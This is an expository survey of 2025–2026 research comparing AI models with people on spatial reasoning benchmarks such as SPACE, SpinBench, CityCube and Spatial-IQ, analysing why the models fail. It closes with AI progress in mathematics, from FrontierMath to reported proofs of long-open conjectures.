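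These abilities are related, but people who are good at one aren't always good at the others. *11PLUS-BENCH* (2025), a study by researchers at Microsoft, Cambridge and elsewhere, cites work by the psychologists Mary Hegarty and David Waller that found mental rotation and perspective taking to be separable. Mental rotation involves imagining an object turning, while perspective taking involves imagining a fixed arrangement of objects from a different position. Navigation also requires someone to build up a layout from many partial views and remember it. Scores on pencil-and-paper tests of the other abilities explain only some of the differences in how well people navigate, so a model that did well on rotation would still need a separate test of navigation.

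### Scores of people and models

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) turned fifteen tasks from psychology into a test called SPACE. With pictures, the best model scored 33.3% on mental rotation, against 78.5% for people, and the best score on perspective taking was 28.0%, against 80.0%. Guessing would have given 25% on both. For navigation, the models watched a recording of a walk through a virtual environment and then had to repeat it. The best model scored 7.4% on a scale that penalises detours. Models came much closer to people at finding target objects in a grid full of distractions, where the best model scored 90.5% and people 95%. The models date from 2024 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

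The other four tests cover overlapping abilities with different material. 11Plus-Bench uses questions from aptitude tests for children of about eleven, including paper folding, hidden shapes and flat patterns that fold into cubes. *SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 models on pictures of household objects, cars and faces, emphasizing rotation and changes of viewpoint. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpatiaLab, a set of 1,400 questions about cluttered real-world images. These images contain 21 objects on average, more than half of them partly hidden. CityCube uses questions about city scenes shown from several viewpoints in the air and on the ground. The most recent CityCube results are in *SpatialSkill* (Zuo, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

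| Test | Date | Best-scoring model | Model score | Human score | Who the humans were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE, eight picture tasks | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 89% | People who took the multiple-choice tasks |
| 11Plus-Bench | 2025 | o3 | 39% | 72%, 85% and 87% | Three people with science or engineering backgrounds |
| SpinBench | April 2026 | GPT-5 | 78.5% | 91.2% | Twelve adults, one of whom answered every question |
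| SpatiaLab, multiple choice | 2026 | InternVL3.5-72B | 54.9% | 87.6% | Human annotators |
| SpatiaLab, open answers | 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 40.9% | 64.9% | Human annotators |
| CityCube | September 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | 88.3% | Participants in the original CityCube study |

The SPACE figures are averages over the eight small-scale picture tasks that have human scores. The 11Plus-Bench comparison is approximate, because o3's 39% is an average over all 915 questions, while the three people answered a sample of 402 with a more even mix of tasks.

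The human baselines are much weaker than those of a proper psychological test, which would use hundreds or thousands of people. Three people with technical educations can't represent the general population, and even they missed between 13% and 28% of questions meant for children. On SpinBench, eleven of the twelve participants answered 200 questions each, spread over 51 kinds of question. That is only about four of each kind per person, enough for a reasonable overall average but not for precise scores on particular skills. The testing program also gave people advantages that the models didn't have. It grouped similar questions together and told people whether they were right, so they could learn as they went, and it let them flag confusing questions for removal.

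Even so, the choice of participants can't easily explain gaps of 30 points. SpatiaLab's open-answer format is a useful check because people find it hard too. Without options to choose from, the human score fell from 87.6% to 64.9% and the best model score from 54.9% to 40.9%. The gap narrowed from 33 points to 24 but remained large.

The models' age matters more. The OpenAI models in SpatiaLab were small ones such as GPT-5-mini, and SpinBench's best model, GPT-5, came out in 2025. Only the CityCube results include models from the summer of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.1%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 52.1%, slightly below the 53.0% scored by Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model. That same summer, Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Its skill in mathematics had not carried over to questions about city scenes, at least with the companies' standard settings that Zuo and colleagues used.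 It is an open question whether GPT-6 or Claude Fable still has this gap, and the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is a good reason not to assume so.

### Perspective taking and world knowledge

The gap between people and models on CityCube is 30 points overall, but it varies widely by type of question. On perspective taking, people scored 87.4% and the best unaided model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 49.4%, a gap of 38 points. On questions that draw on world knowledge, people scored 78.6% and the best models 73.4%, a gap of about five points. Judging by the reported percentages, there were 128 world-knowledge questions, so five points come to about seven questions, few enough that chance could account for the difference.

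One would expect this pattern from systems that have read a great deal but never walked down a street. World knowledge is crystallised intelligence, where models have the advantage, and people scored lowest in that category. Perspective taking requires transforming each scene anew, which can't be done by recalling facts about cities. The human scores come from the original CityCube study, so the people may not have answered exactly the same questions as the models. That is more likely to matter for a gap of five points than for one of 38.

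SpinBench shows one way perspective taking goes wrong. In some of its questions, the test-taker sees pictures of a person's face before and after a turn and has to say which way the person turned. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% when asked to answer from the viewer's point of view, but 17% when asked to answer from the person's. Guessing between left and right would give 50%, so the model must have answered most of the second set from the viewer's point of view despite the instructions. People did better from the person's point of view (81%) than from the viewer's (62%). GPT-5 scored 78% from the person's point of view, about level with people, and 81% from the viewer's, ahead of them, although the human figures are rough.

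Zhang and colleagues suggest that models favour the viewer's side because most picture descriptions in their training data do. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. GPT-5's results show that the bias isn't inherent to language models.

A lack of good strategies could also explain the errors. Zuo and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving four models a written manual on planning, lining up viewpoints and avoiding common mistakes. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, had extracted the advice from records of earlier attempts. Overall scores on CityCube rose by 2.7 to 4.9 percentage points, and the best score on perspective taking rose to 51.9%, still 35 points below the human score. Advice on strategy seems to help much less with city scenes than it did with the ARC-AGI-3 games, though a manual written by a stronger model or a person would have been a better test.

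### Spatial problems described in words

A model may fail a picture question because it misread the picture. SPACE checked for this in most of its tasks by presenting the same scenes as text, using grids of characters. On perspective taking, the best model score rose from 28.0% with pictures to 67.5% with text, not far below the 75.0% that people scored on the text version. Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider the two versions of this task closely matched, so much of the original gap between models and people seems to have come from the pictures. But the models also answered non-spatial questions about the pictures well, so they could interpret at least some of what the pictures showed.

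People, by contrast, did worse with text. When asked to pick the correct map of an environment, they got every question right with pictures of the layout but only 66.7% with character grids. The best model score rose from 45.0% with pictures to 51.7% with grids. The format researchers choose can therefore greatly change how people and models compare.

Some difficulties with viewpoints remain when a test uses only text. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) tested models on grids described in words. Most models understood the basic layout but struggled with directions relative to someone inside the grid, such as "to your left". They also had trouble recognising three-dimensional shapes from lists of coordinates. Models that could also take images did not seem to have gained an understanding of three-dimensional space that carried over to these tasks.

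Some SpinBench questions include a picture but also state the relevant facts in words. In one, a meat can is closer to the viewer than a pudding box when seen from the front, and the task is to name the object on the left when seen from the left side of the scene. The answer is the pudding box, because the far side of the scene is now on the viewer's left. GPT-5 answered about 76% of such side-view questions correctly, compared with about 95% for people. It was always right about which object would look closer from behind. A simple verbal rule can handle that view, which only swaps near and far, but for a side view the model has to work out which of near and far becomes left and which becomes right.

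Navigation has a similar divide between easier and harder tasks. In *Limits of Spatial Reasoning Using LLMs*, Ithivatana and Bennett (2026) gave GPT-5-mini 100 problems per experiment about a warehouse laid out on a grid, and used a simulation to work out the correct answers. In one kind of task, the model had to follow a list of movements and then give its final direction from a target object. In the other, it had to find the shortest route itself, sometimes while carrying an object or pushing pallets into place in a set order. Its accuracy at following instructions was high for short and moderately long routes and declined for long ones, while the drop was much sharper on planning tasks.

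To follow a route, a model only has to track one position and one heading, which it can write down after each step. Planning requires it to come up with possible routes and compare them. If an agent can go forward, turn left or turn right, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten actions. Planning is harder when the agent has to push objects, because a pallet in a corner can't be pushed out again, and an early mistake may not show up until much later.

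Accuracy fell less when the problems used coloured walls as landmarks than when they used compass directions. Compass directions are as fixed as walls, so the difference suggests that the models were sensitive to how a problem was described.

Ithivatana and Bennett also gave a smaller set of planning problems to three stronger models, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok Expert, and ordered pushing was still difficult for them. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than all three. Astra planned its moves well in ARC-AGI-3, so it would be surprising if it still had serious trouble with short warehouse routes.

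### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

Two systems with the same score can make quite different mistakes. If models and people struggle with the same questions, that is some evidence that both face similar demands, even if they meet those demands in different ways. SpinBench and 11Plus-Bench both compared which questions models and people find hard, and their results seem at first to conflict.

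On SpinBench, models tended to be less accurate on the kinds of question that took people longer. The correlation was −0.54, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none, which leaves about 70% of the variation in model accuracy unexplained. People took two to ten seconds to recognise the same object in different pictures, and larger models did this well. People took 33 seconds to choose the correct view from behind when some objects were completely hidden, and models did this badly. There were clear exceptions, such as the turning faces, where people needed 14 seconds to judge the viewer's side and often got it wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect.

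*11PLUS-BENCH* examined individual questions instead of whole categories. Experts recorded the complexity of each question's patterns and the reasoning steps it required. The researchers then trained a program to predict, from these records and the image's resolution, whether a given person or model would answer correctly. Its predictions were better than chance for all three people but not for most models, and the researchers concluded that the models' success on individual questions was largely random.

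The two findings are compatible. SpinBench averaged over 43 models and many questions of each kind, which reduces the effect of chance and leaves the broad pattern. 11Plus-Bench found the same broad pattern when it grouped questions by how many of the three people had answered them correctly. Models did better on the groups that people found easier, but the pattern disappeared at the level of single questions.

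Low scores alone could produce much of this randomness. If o3 knew the answers to some questions and guessed the rest from four or five options, a score of 39% would mean that between about two fifths and half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and nothing about a question predicts a lucky guess. The people scored at least 72%, so a much smaller share of their correct answers can have been luck. A model that scored 80% might be as predictable as a person, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears that people and models reason differently.

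Models resembled people more closely in effort. Questions that needed more reasoning steps took people longer, and models wrote more before answering them. But longer responses were not more likely to be right. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.02. Zuo and colleagues found something similar on CityCube when they compared answers with and without the manual. Output grew most on questions where a model's answer changed from right to wrong, reaching nearly five times its former length for one model and more than eight times for another.

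## Experiments on why models fail spatial tasks

A model can get a spatial question wrong because it misreads the picture, for instance by taking two boxes for one, or because it reads the picture correctly but reasons incorrectly from it. An overall score doesn't distinguish these failures, so researchers have run experiments to separate them. Both kinds occur, and much of the difficulty seems to be in an intermediate step, working out a three-dimensional layout from a flat picture.

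### Counting boxes in a stack

*Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) borrows its main task, block counting, from the Kaufman Assessment Battery for Children, an intelligence test. The test-taker sees a stack of identical objects, usually boxes, and says how many there are. Hidden objects count only if they must be there to hold up a visible one.

Suppose four columns of boxes stand in a two-by-two square, and the viewer looks down on them from beyond the nearest corner. The farthest column is three boxes high and the others are one box high. The viewer can see the three low boxes and the upper two boxes of the tall column, which makes five. The bottom box of the tall column is hidden, but it must be there because boxes can't float, so the total is six. A box hidden behind the tall column wouldn't count, since nothing rests on it. The researchers removed such boxes from their scenes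 so that every question had one answer.

They also asked nine simpler questions about each stack. One is what kind of object it contains. The other eight, with the answers for this example, are the number of:

- separate clusters (1)
- columns (4)
- layers (3)
- visible boxes (5)
- boxes in the top layer (1)
- visible boxes directly under the top ones (1)
- visible boxes anywhere below the top ones in the same columns (1)
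- visible boxes resting directly on a hidden one (1)

The answer to the last question approximates the number of hidden boxes, but it is too low when one hidden box is on top of another, as in 17.9% of the pictures.

The test has 3,000 computer-generated pictures of box stacks, each at most four boxes wide, deep and high. Models received each question separately. The human answers came from NVIDIA's annotation staff, who worked through batches of 100 questions of one kind after three practice questions with feedback. The table shows the results for people and four of the models, in per cent.

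| | Total correct | Visible boxes correct | Hidden-box question correct | Total correct when both parts were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.1 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.7 | 19.2 | 49.2 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8 | 17.7 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 51.4 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 47.4 | 56.2 |

About half of the pictures contained no hidden boxes, so answering zero every time would have scored about 51% on the hidden-box question. No model did noticeably better than that. Larger stacks were harder for both people and models. People's accuracy on the total fell from 95.5% for stacks of four to eight objects to 69.1% for stacks of 26 or more, while accuracy across all eight models tested fell from 31.5% to 1.0%.

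The models might have done better under other conditions. The prompt told them to answer in as few words as possible, and Rim and colleagues don't report how much hidden reasoning each model could do before answering. The study appeared in July 2026 and did not include GPT-6 or Claude Fable.

### Right totals from wrong parts

The total is the sum of the visible and hidden boxes, so someone who counts and adds the two should seldom get the total right after getting either part wrong, but the models did so quite often. Judging by the published percentages, Gemini 3 Pro got the number of visible boxes, hidden boxes or both wrong on more than half of the stacks where its total was correct, compared with about a quarter for people.

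A model's answers are consistent if its visible and hidden counts add up to its total, even if the counts are wrong. In the example above, a model that reports four visible boxes, two hidden ones and a total of six gets both counts wrong, but the errors cancel out. Gemini and Qwen3.5-27B had similar scores on the total, but Gemini's answers were consistent on only 18.6% of stacks, compared with 64.2% for Qwen. People's answers were consistent on 69.1%.

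Gemini may have been estimating the total instead of counting, and a multiple-choice version of the test suggests the same of all the models. With five numbers to choose from, people scored 86.2%, while every model scored about 20%, the same as guessing. A model that counted 15% of the stacks correctly and guessed the rest would have scored about 32%. Either many of the correct totals in the first version were lucky estimates, or the multiple-choice format itself lowered the models' scores.

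Rim and colleagues point out that asking the questions separately shows only whether the model's answers are consistent, not how it reached the total. The human comparison may also understate people's consistency, because the staff worked in batches of one kind of question, so one person may have counted the visible boxes in a picture and another the total.

### Seeing the boxes and seeing the layout

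Identical boxes are hard to tell apart, so the researchers rendered some of the scenes again with boxes in distinct colours. They tested three models on these scenes, and accuracy on the total rose from 16.5% to 24.3% for Qwen, from 14.3% to 21.6% for Claude and from 15.0% to 21.5% for Gemini. It would have risen far more if the main obstacle had been finding where one box ends and the next begins. But colour doesn't show how far back each box stands or which column it belongs to, and judging that is arguably part of seeing too.

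A second check used only the stacks on which a model had correctly counted the clusters, columns, layers and visible boxes. On these, Qwen got 78.9% of the totals right and Gemini 71.2%, so most wrong totals came with some error in reading the picture. GPT-5.4 still got 37.0% of the totals wrong, compared with 4.4% for people, which Rim and colleagues interpret as a remaining gap in reasoning. The GPT-5.4 figure is rough because it comes from ten errors on 27 stacks, but those stacks were probably among the easiest in the test, so ten errors is a rather poor result.

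*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) narrows down where the difficulty arises using BedBench, a test that shows each object from two opposite sides. The objects are made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, and one question asks how many blocks there are of each colour. Of 30 volunteers, 28 got every colour right. The best of 16 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got every colour right for 7.2% of objects.

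When the researchers laid the same blocks out as flat tiles, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Many of the remaining errors came from confusing gold with yellow. Treating these as one colour raised the score to 89.8% on the tiles, but only to 6.0% on the three-dimensional objects. So the model could count coloured blocks, but not when they formed a solid object. The tiles removed several difficulties, including blocks that cover each other and the need to combine two views, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most.

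The encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers, seems to have kept most of the information the model needed. When the researchers trained Qwen on 800 examples without changing its encoder, its score on the three-dimensional objects rose to 68.6%. This suggests that before the training, the rest of the model hadn't learned to turn that information into a layout.

Both kinds of error also appear in somewhat newer models. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on drawings of block towers with hidden supports. GPT-5.5 scored 33.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 18.7%, while 30 adults averaged 68.8% on a smaller set. Lin switched off the models' reasoning, and GPT-5.5 received the images at low detail, so both models could probably do better. In a separate run, Lin asked the models to write out their working on the towers and two other kinds of puzzle. Of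 180 answers, 116 were wrong, and an automatic classification attributed 72 of these to misreading the image and 41 to faulty reasoning. This split is only a rough guide, because a written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

### Turning objects with and without a tool

People and models seemed to be nearly level on one spatial task. In Spatial-IQ's mental rotation task, test-takers see the same stack of boxes from two viewpoints and count the boxes visible only in the second picture. When the viewpoints were 90 degrees apart, people scored 46.4% and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 40.1%.

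The similar scores reflect the answer format more than the models' ability. When the options were five pictures with the relevant boxes coloured in, people scored 96.5% and Claude scored 41.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. People could evidently tell which boxes had come into view, but something about giving the answer as a number led them to make mistakes. The picture version was also flawed, because part of the models' instructions named the wrong view as the coloured one. This may have lowered the models' scores, but it probably doesn't account for the whole 55-point gap between people and Claude.

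Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, tested whether a model would do better if it didn't have to imagine the rotation. They used 40 problems from the 3D rotation task in SpatialViz, a collection of spatial tests, so each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points. Each one shows a stack of cubes and three alternatives, and the test-taker has to find the alternative that can't be a rotation of the original. Random guessing would get about a third right. They gave GPT-5.2 a tool that held a three-dimensional model of each object, rotated it on command and returned pictures.

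| Condition | What the model still had to do | Correct out of 40 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | Everything | 20 | 50% |
| Step-by-step rotation (ten runs) | Choose each turn and recognise a match | 20–25 | 50–62.5% |
| Views from all round (one run) | Find the matching view | 21 | 52.5% |
| Reset to a common view (several prompts) | Compare aligned pictures | 34–39 | 85–97.5% |

People scored about 79% on this task in the original SpatialViz study, without a tool.

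In the step-by-step condition, the tool stores the object's shape and rotates it, while the model has to choose each rotation and check whether the result looks more like the target. This increased the number of problems solved by between zero and five. When the model is given views from all round the object, it doesn't have to plan rotations and only has to find a matching picture. This barely helped, which suggests that planning was not the main obstacle, although a full circle of views doesn't always include the exact one needed.

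Resetting removes rotation from the problem, so two copies of the same object look identical and the model only has to spot the odd one out. GPT-5.2's high scores show that it could see these stacks well enough to compare them once they were lined up. People had to work out the rotation themselves, so the scores don't show that the model beat them.

The researchers then tested simpler skills. They showed GPT-5.2 pairs of pictures in which an object had turned by 15 degrees and asked which way it had turned. The model answered one of six correctly, possibly by luck, since it said "right" four times. When it could use the tool for up to twelve rounds to make one view match another, it succeeded with 14 of 80 pairs. VGGT, a specialised vision model trained to work out camera positions, found the correct rotation for 41 of the 80. VGGT is also a transformer, so that basic design doesn't rule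 out the skill.

Hayashi and Hirata conclude that current models lack basic visual abilities: judging depth, seeing two pictures as one object in motion and predicting what the next view will look like. The errors about direction support the second of these, but six trials with one model are weak evidence that an ability is missing, and none of the trials tested depth alone. The set-up also made the task harder because at each step the model saw only the latest pictures from the tool and relied on its own notes for earlier ones, much like the models in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness. Nobody tested people under the same restriction.

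Still, poor memory can't explain why GPT-5.2 misjudged a single small turn. In a transcript that the researchers describe as typical, it described the original stack as five cubes, then as six, and later as six cubes lying flat, although the stack had not changed. The results support the narrower conclusion that GPT-5.2 could not reliably recognise the same object from two angles. The newer GPT-5.4 did no better with the tool, scoring between 45% and 52%.

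### The same problem as text and as an image

If models failed spatial tasks only because they misread pictures, they should do well when given the same problems as text. They sometimes do much better with text, as on the perspective-taking task in SPACE.

Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, found a case where text helped less. They used the Director Task, in which a "director" asks for an object from behind a set of shelves, where the backs of some compartments block the director's view. If the director asks for the smallest star, the right choice is the smallest one the director can see, even if the shelves hold a smaller one. The researchers showed four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 the shelves both as pictures and as grids of characters.

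The models did worse with pictures than with text grids, but they made the same kinds of mistake with both. Across both formats, the reasoning model o3 chose correctly about 97% of the time when no object hidden from the director also fitted the request, and about 37% when one did. Misreading pictures can't explain the mistakes on text grids, so these models also had trouble reasoning about what someone else can see.

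Another of their tasks suggests that the models were relying on simple rules instead. The models see a picture of a person in a room from above and must say how a symbol on the floor looks to that person. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 45% of the time when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer and 57% when they faced nearly the opposite way, but only about 30% at angles in between. A simple rule, such as turning a 6 into a 9, works for opposite viewpoints but not for the others. People take longer on this task as the angle grows but stay accurate, which suggests that they turn the scene in their minds.

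Other experiments linked failures to how models handle images. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10% of spatial puzzles given as text, but only 2.8% when pictures of the puzzles were added to the text. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) traced about 80% of model failures on abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI to misidentifying what was in the image. Scores improved when reading the image and finding the rule were made separate tasks, mostly because models made fewer of these errors.

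A third possibility is that a model reads the picture correctly and could solve the problem but doesn't apply its reasoning to it. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) turned written mathematics problems into images of the same text. Every model tested did worse on the images, even though the models could extract the text from them. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models wrote much shorter answers to problems in image form and skipped the step-by-step working, which may explain the worse results. Training a model on its own reasoning from the text versions, paired with the images, narrowed the gap.

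Writing out more reasoning does not reliably improve models' performance on spatial problems. Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested seventeen models on thirteen spatial benchmarks and found that prompting for a chain of thought consistently lowered accuracy. The models also described visual details after the researchers removed the image, presumably because the wording of the question made those details likely. On BedBench, a short chain of thought made models about 14 points better at saying how many different colours an object had, but their score for counting the blocks of each colour stayed at about 1%. Colours are easy to list in words, but writing out more steps helps much less if the first step records the wrong layout.

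This makes the answer-only prompt in Spatial-IQ less of a concern. It remains a concern because most of these experiments used models from 2025 or early 2026, and a newer model given more time might benefit more from reasoning.

### Training a model to count boxes

Rim and colleagues also tried to teach the skill. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an older open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, which got 2.9% of the totals right. Training it on pictures paired with the correct total raised this to 40.1%. Training it on worked solutions, which counted the columns, layers, visible boxes and hidden boxes before adding up the total, raised it to 46.7%. Adding reinforcement learning after the worked solutions raised it to 62.6%, about 20 percentage points below the human score.

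The reinforcement learning rewarded near misses. Apart from a small bonus for the right format, the reward was

1 − (size of the error ÷ correct total)

with 5 in place of the correct total for stacks of fewer than five boxes, and a minimum of zero. For a stack of ten boxes, an answer of ten earned 1 and an answer of eight earned 0.8. On a separate set of pictures, this training raised accuracy on the first attempt from 36% to 54%. The share of stacks for which at least one of ten attempts was correct hardly changed, rising from 88.8% to 89.9%. So the reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to favour correct answers that it could already produce some of the time.

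Memorization alone does not explain the improvement, because the training and test sets had no structures in common. The model trained only on cubes, but it scored between 56% and 60% on boxes and cans, compared with 66% on cubes. A smaller version with 7 billion parameters improved from 4% to 38% on photographs of 50 real stacks of cardboard boxes. Some of what the models learned about stacks carried over to new objects and real scenes, although the photograph test was small.

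The model trained only on totals reached 40.1% on the total, but when asked about columns, layers or hidden boxes, it repeated the total 88% of the time. This was partly because its training had taught it to respond to any such picture with a total, so it may have known more than its answers showed. Even so, judged only by its higher score on the main task, it would have seemed to understand stacks much better than it could demonstrate.

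Rim and colleagues did not test whether the trained models improved at other spatial tasks, such as paper folding or even their own mental rotation questions. BedBench gives some reason to doubt that they would. After its training, Qwen3.5-27B could usually count the blocks of each colour in a picture, but when asked which colours were most common, it was right only 35.0% of the time. When the researchers gave it its own counts as text, it was right 74.2% of the time. Even for objects whose colours it had counted perfectly, it named the most common ones correctly from the picture in only 40.8% of cases. A person who had counted the colours could answer from the counts, but the model often failed to use what it had learned about one question to answer a closely related one.

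In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) found better transfer when they trained models on questions about which way objects face and how they have turned. Scores on other spatial benchmarks rose by up to 27%. This is weak evidence for a broad spatial ability, because 27% was the largest gain and at least some of those benchmarks also include questions about orientation. But it does suggest that gains from spatial training can extend beyond one test.

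On present evidence, these models can learn to count boxes and apply the skill to new stacks, but nobody has shown that this gives them a general spatial ability. The learning was also inefficient by Chollet's standard. The training set held more than 120,000 pictures, while the human annotators had three practice questions before each batch. But people also bring a lifetime of handling objects to the task, which Chollet's definition would also count as experience.

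## Mathematics, from exams to open problems

Mathematics provides some of the strongest evidence that language models can reason, because a trained reader or a suitable program can check a proof step by step, and a model can't have memorised the solution to a problem nobody has solved. By autumn 2026, models were solving many open problems, including several that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

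The argument works best for famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians would have noticed a proof. Solutions to lesser-known problems can be overlooked. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the many questions Paul Erdős left behind. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of these went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone updating the list. A model could have read one of those forgotten proofs.

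### From school contests to research questions

High-school mathematics was still difficult for models in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Olympiad problems are new each year, but they are written to have fairly short solutions using school-level methods.

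Epoch AI's hardest set of exam-style questions, FrontierMath Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with definite answers. The best model scored about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the set saturated.

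A correct final answer doesn't prove that the working was sound, so a group of mathematicians set up First Proof, which asks for complete proofs. They chose research questions that were unlikely to be in any training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models solved more than half of the first ten questions within a week in February 2026, with varying amounts of human help.

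The second set, in June, had stricter rules. The organisers admitted only systems built on publicly available models and paid experts to grade the answers (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). The experts accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as journals do when they accept papers with small revisions. The best system got six or seven of the ten questions right, depending on how one counts borderline answers.

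Researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built that system around ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which scored only four or five when OpenAI entered it directly. When the system got stuck, it could consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini. Its extra points therefore came from the harness and the other models, much as memory settings raised scores on ARC-AGI-3.

### Waves and prime numbers

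A circular ripple travelling inwards across a pond piles up into a tall peak at the centre, then spreads out again a moment later. The local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, holds that waves in general behave somewhat like this. They can focus very sharply, but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than the maximum.

Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proof for every dimension, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the key was an additional differential equation that the model constructed for the proof. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Mathematicians had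 proved that conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025.

The model wrote both the ordinary proof and the Lean version, and outside mathematicians got involved mainly afterwards. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to be "shepherds" and organise groups to make sense of the results.

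People contributed much more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 as part of his work on the prime numbers. Primes thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis limits the error in that estimate. For example, there are roughly 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the hypothesis keeps the error below about 10²⁰, the square root of 10⁴⁰, ignoring smaller factors.

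OpenAI published a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. It replaces the square root with the power 7/8, so the error in this example could be as large as 10³⁵. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models. He says he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

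The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version grew to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

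Lean has checked that the steps are valid, so nobody needs to read all those pages to find out. But Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still have to make sure the statement in Lean is the one people care about. This was easy for the quasi-Riemann proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the Lean library's own definition of Riemann's function.

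A Lean proof can also cover only part of a result. On 4 December OpenAI refuted the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that a space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere must also match it in the finer sense needed for calculus. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many.

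### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, almost every line through its centre changes direction, but the axis doesn't. The plane through the equator also stays in place, although the points in it move around. Mathematicians call the axis and the plane invariant subspaces of the rotation because the rotation maps each onto itself.

A rotation is an example of an operator, a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. In a space with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator keeps at least one line in place. Finding that line means solving a polynomial equation, which always has a complex solution.

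The invariant subspace problem asks whether something similar is true in Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. Each point is an endless list of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. The question covers all operators that stretch points by no more than some fixed factor. It accepts an invariant subspace of any size except the two trivial ones, the zero point alone and the whole space. (The subspace must also be closed, meaning that it contains every point its members get arbitrarily close to.)

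The shift is a good operator to try first. It moves every entry one place to the right and puts a zero at the front, so (a, b, c, …) becomes (0, a, b, …). The shift maps no line to itself, but the lists that begin with zero form an invariant subspace, because the shift turns each of them into another list that begins with zero.

A counterexample needs an operator with no such trap. For every starting point except zero, combinations of that point and the results of applying the operator repeatedly must come as close as one likes to every point in the space. The shift passes this test from (1, 0, 0, …) but fails from (0, 1, 0, …), because it never moves anything back to the first place. A counterexample must therefore send something back from later places to earlier ones, whatever the starting point, without creating a new trap.

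An internal Claude model at Anthropic found an operator on a Hilbert space without invariant subspaces, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes the operator in its plain-language summary as a stack of tiny shifting blocks. Mathematicians had already built such operators on some Banach spaces, a broader family in which angles need not be defined, but the extra structure of Hilbert space had kept the question open there.

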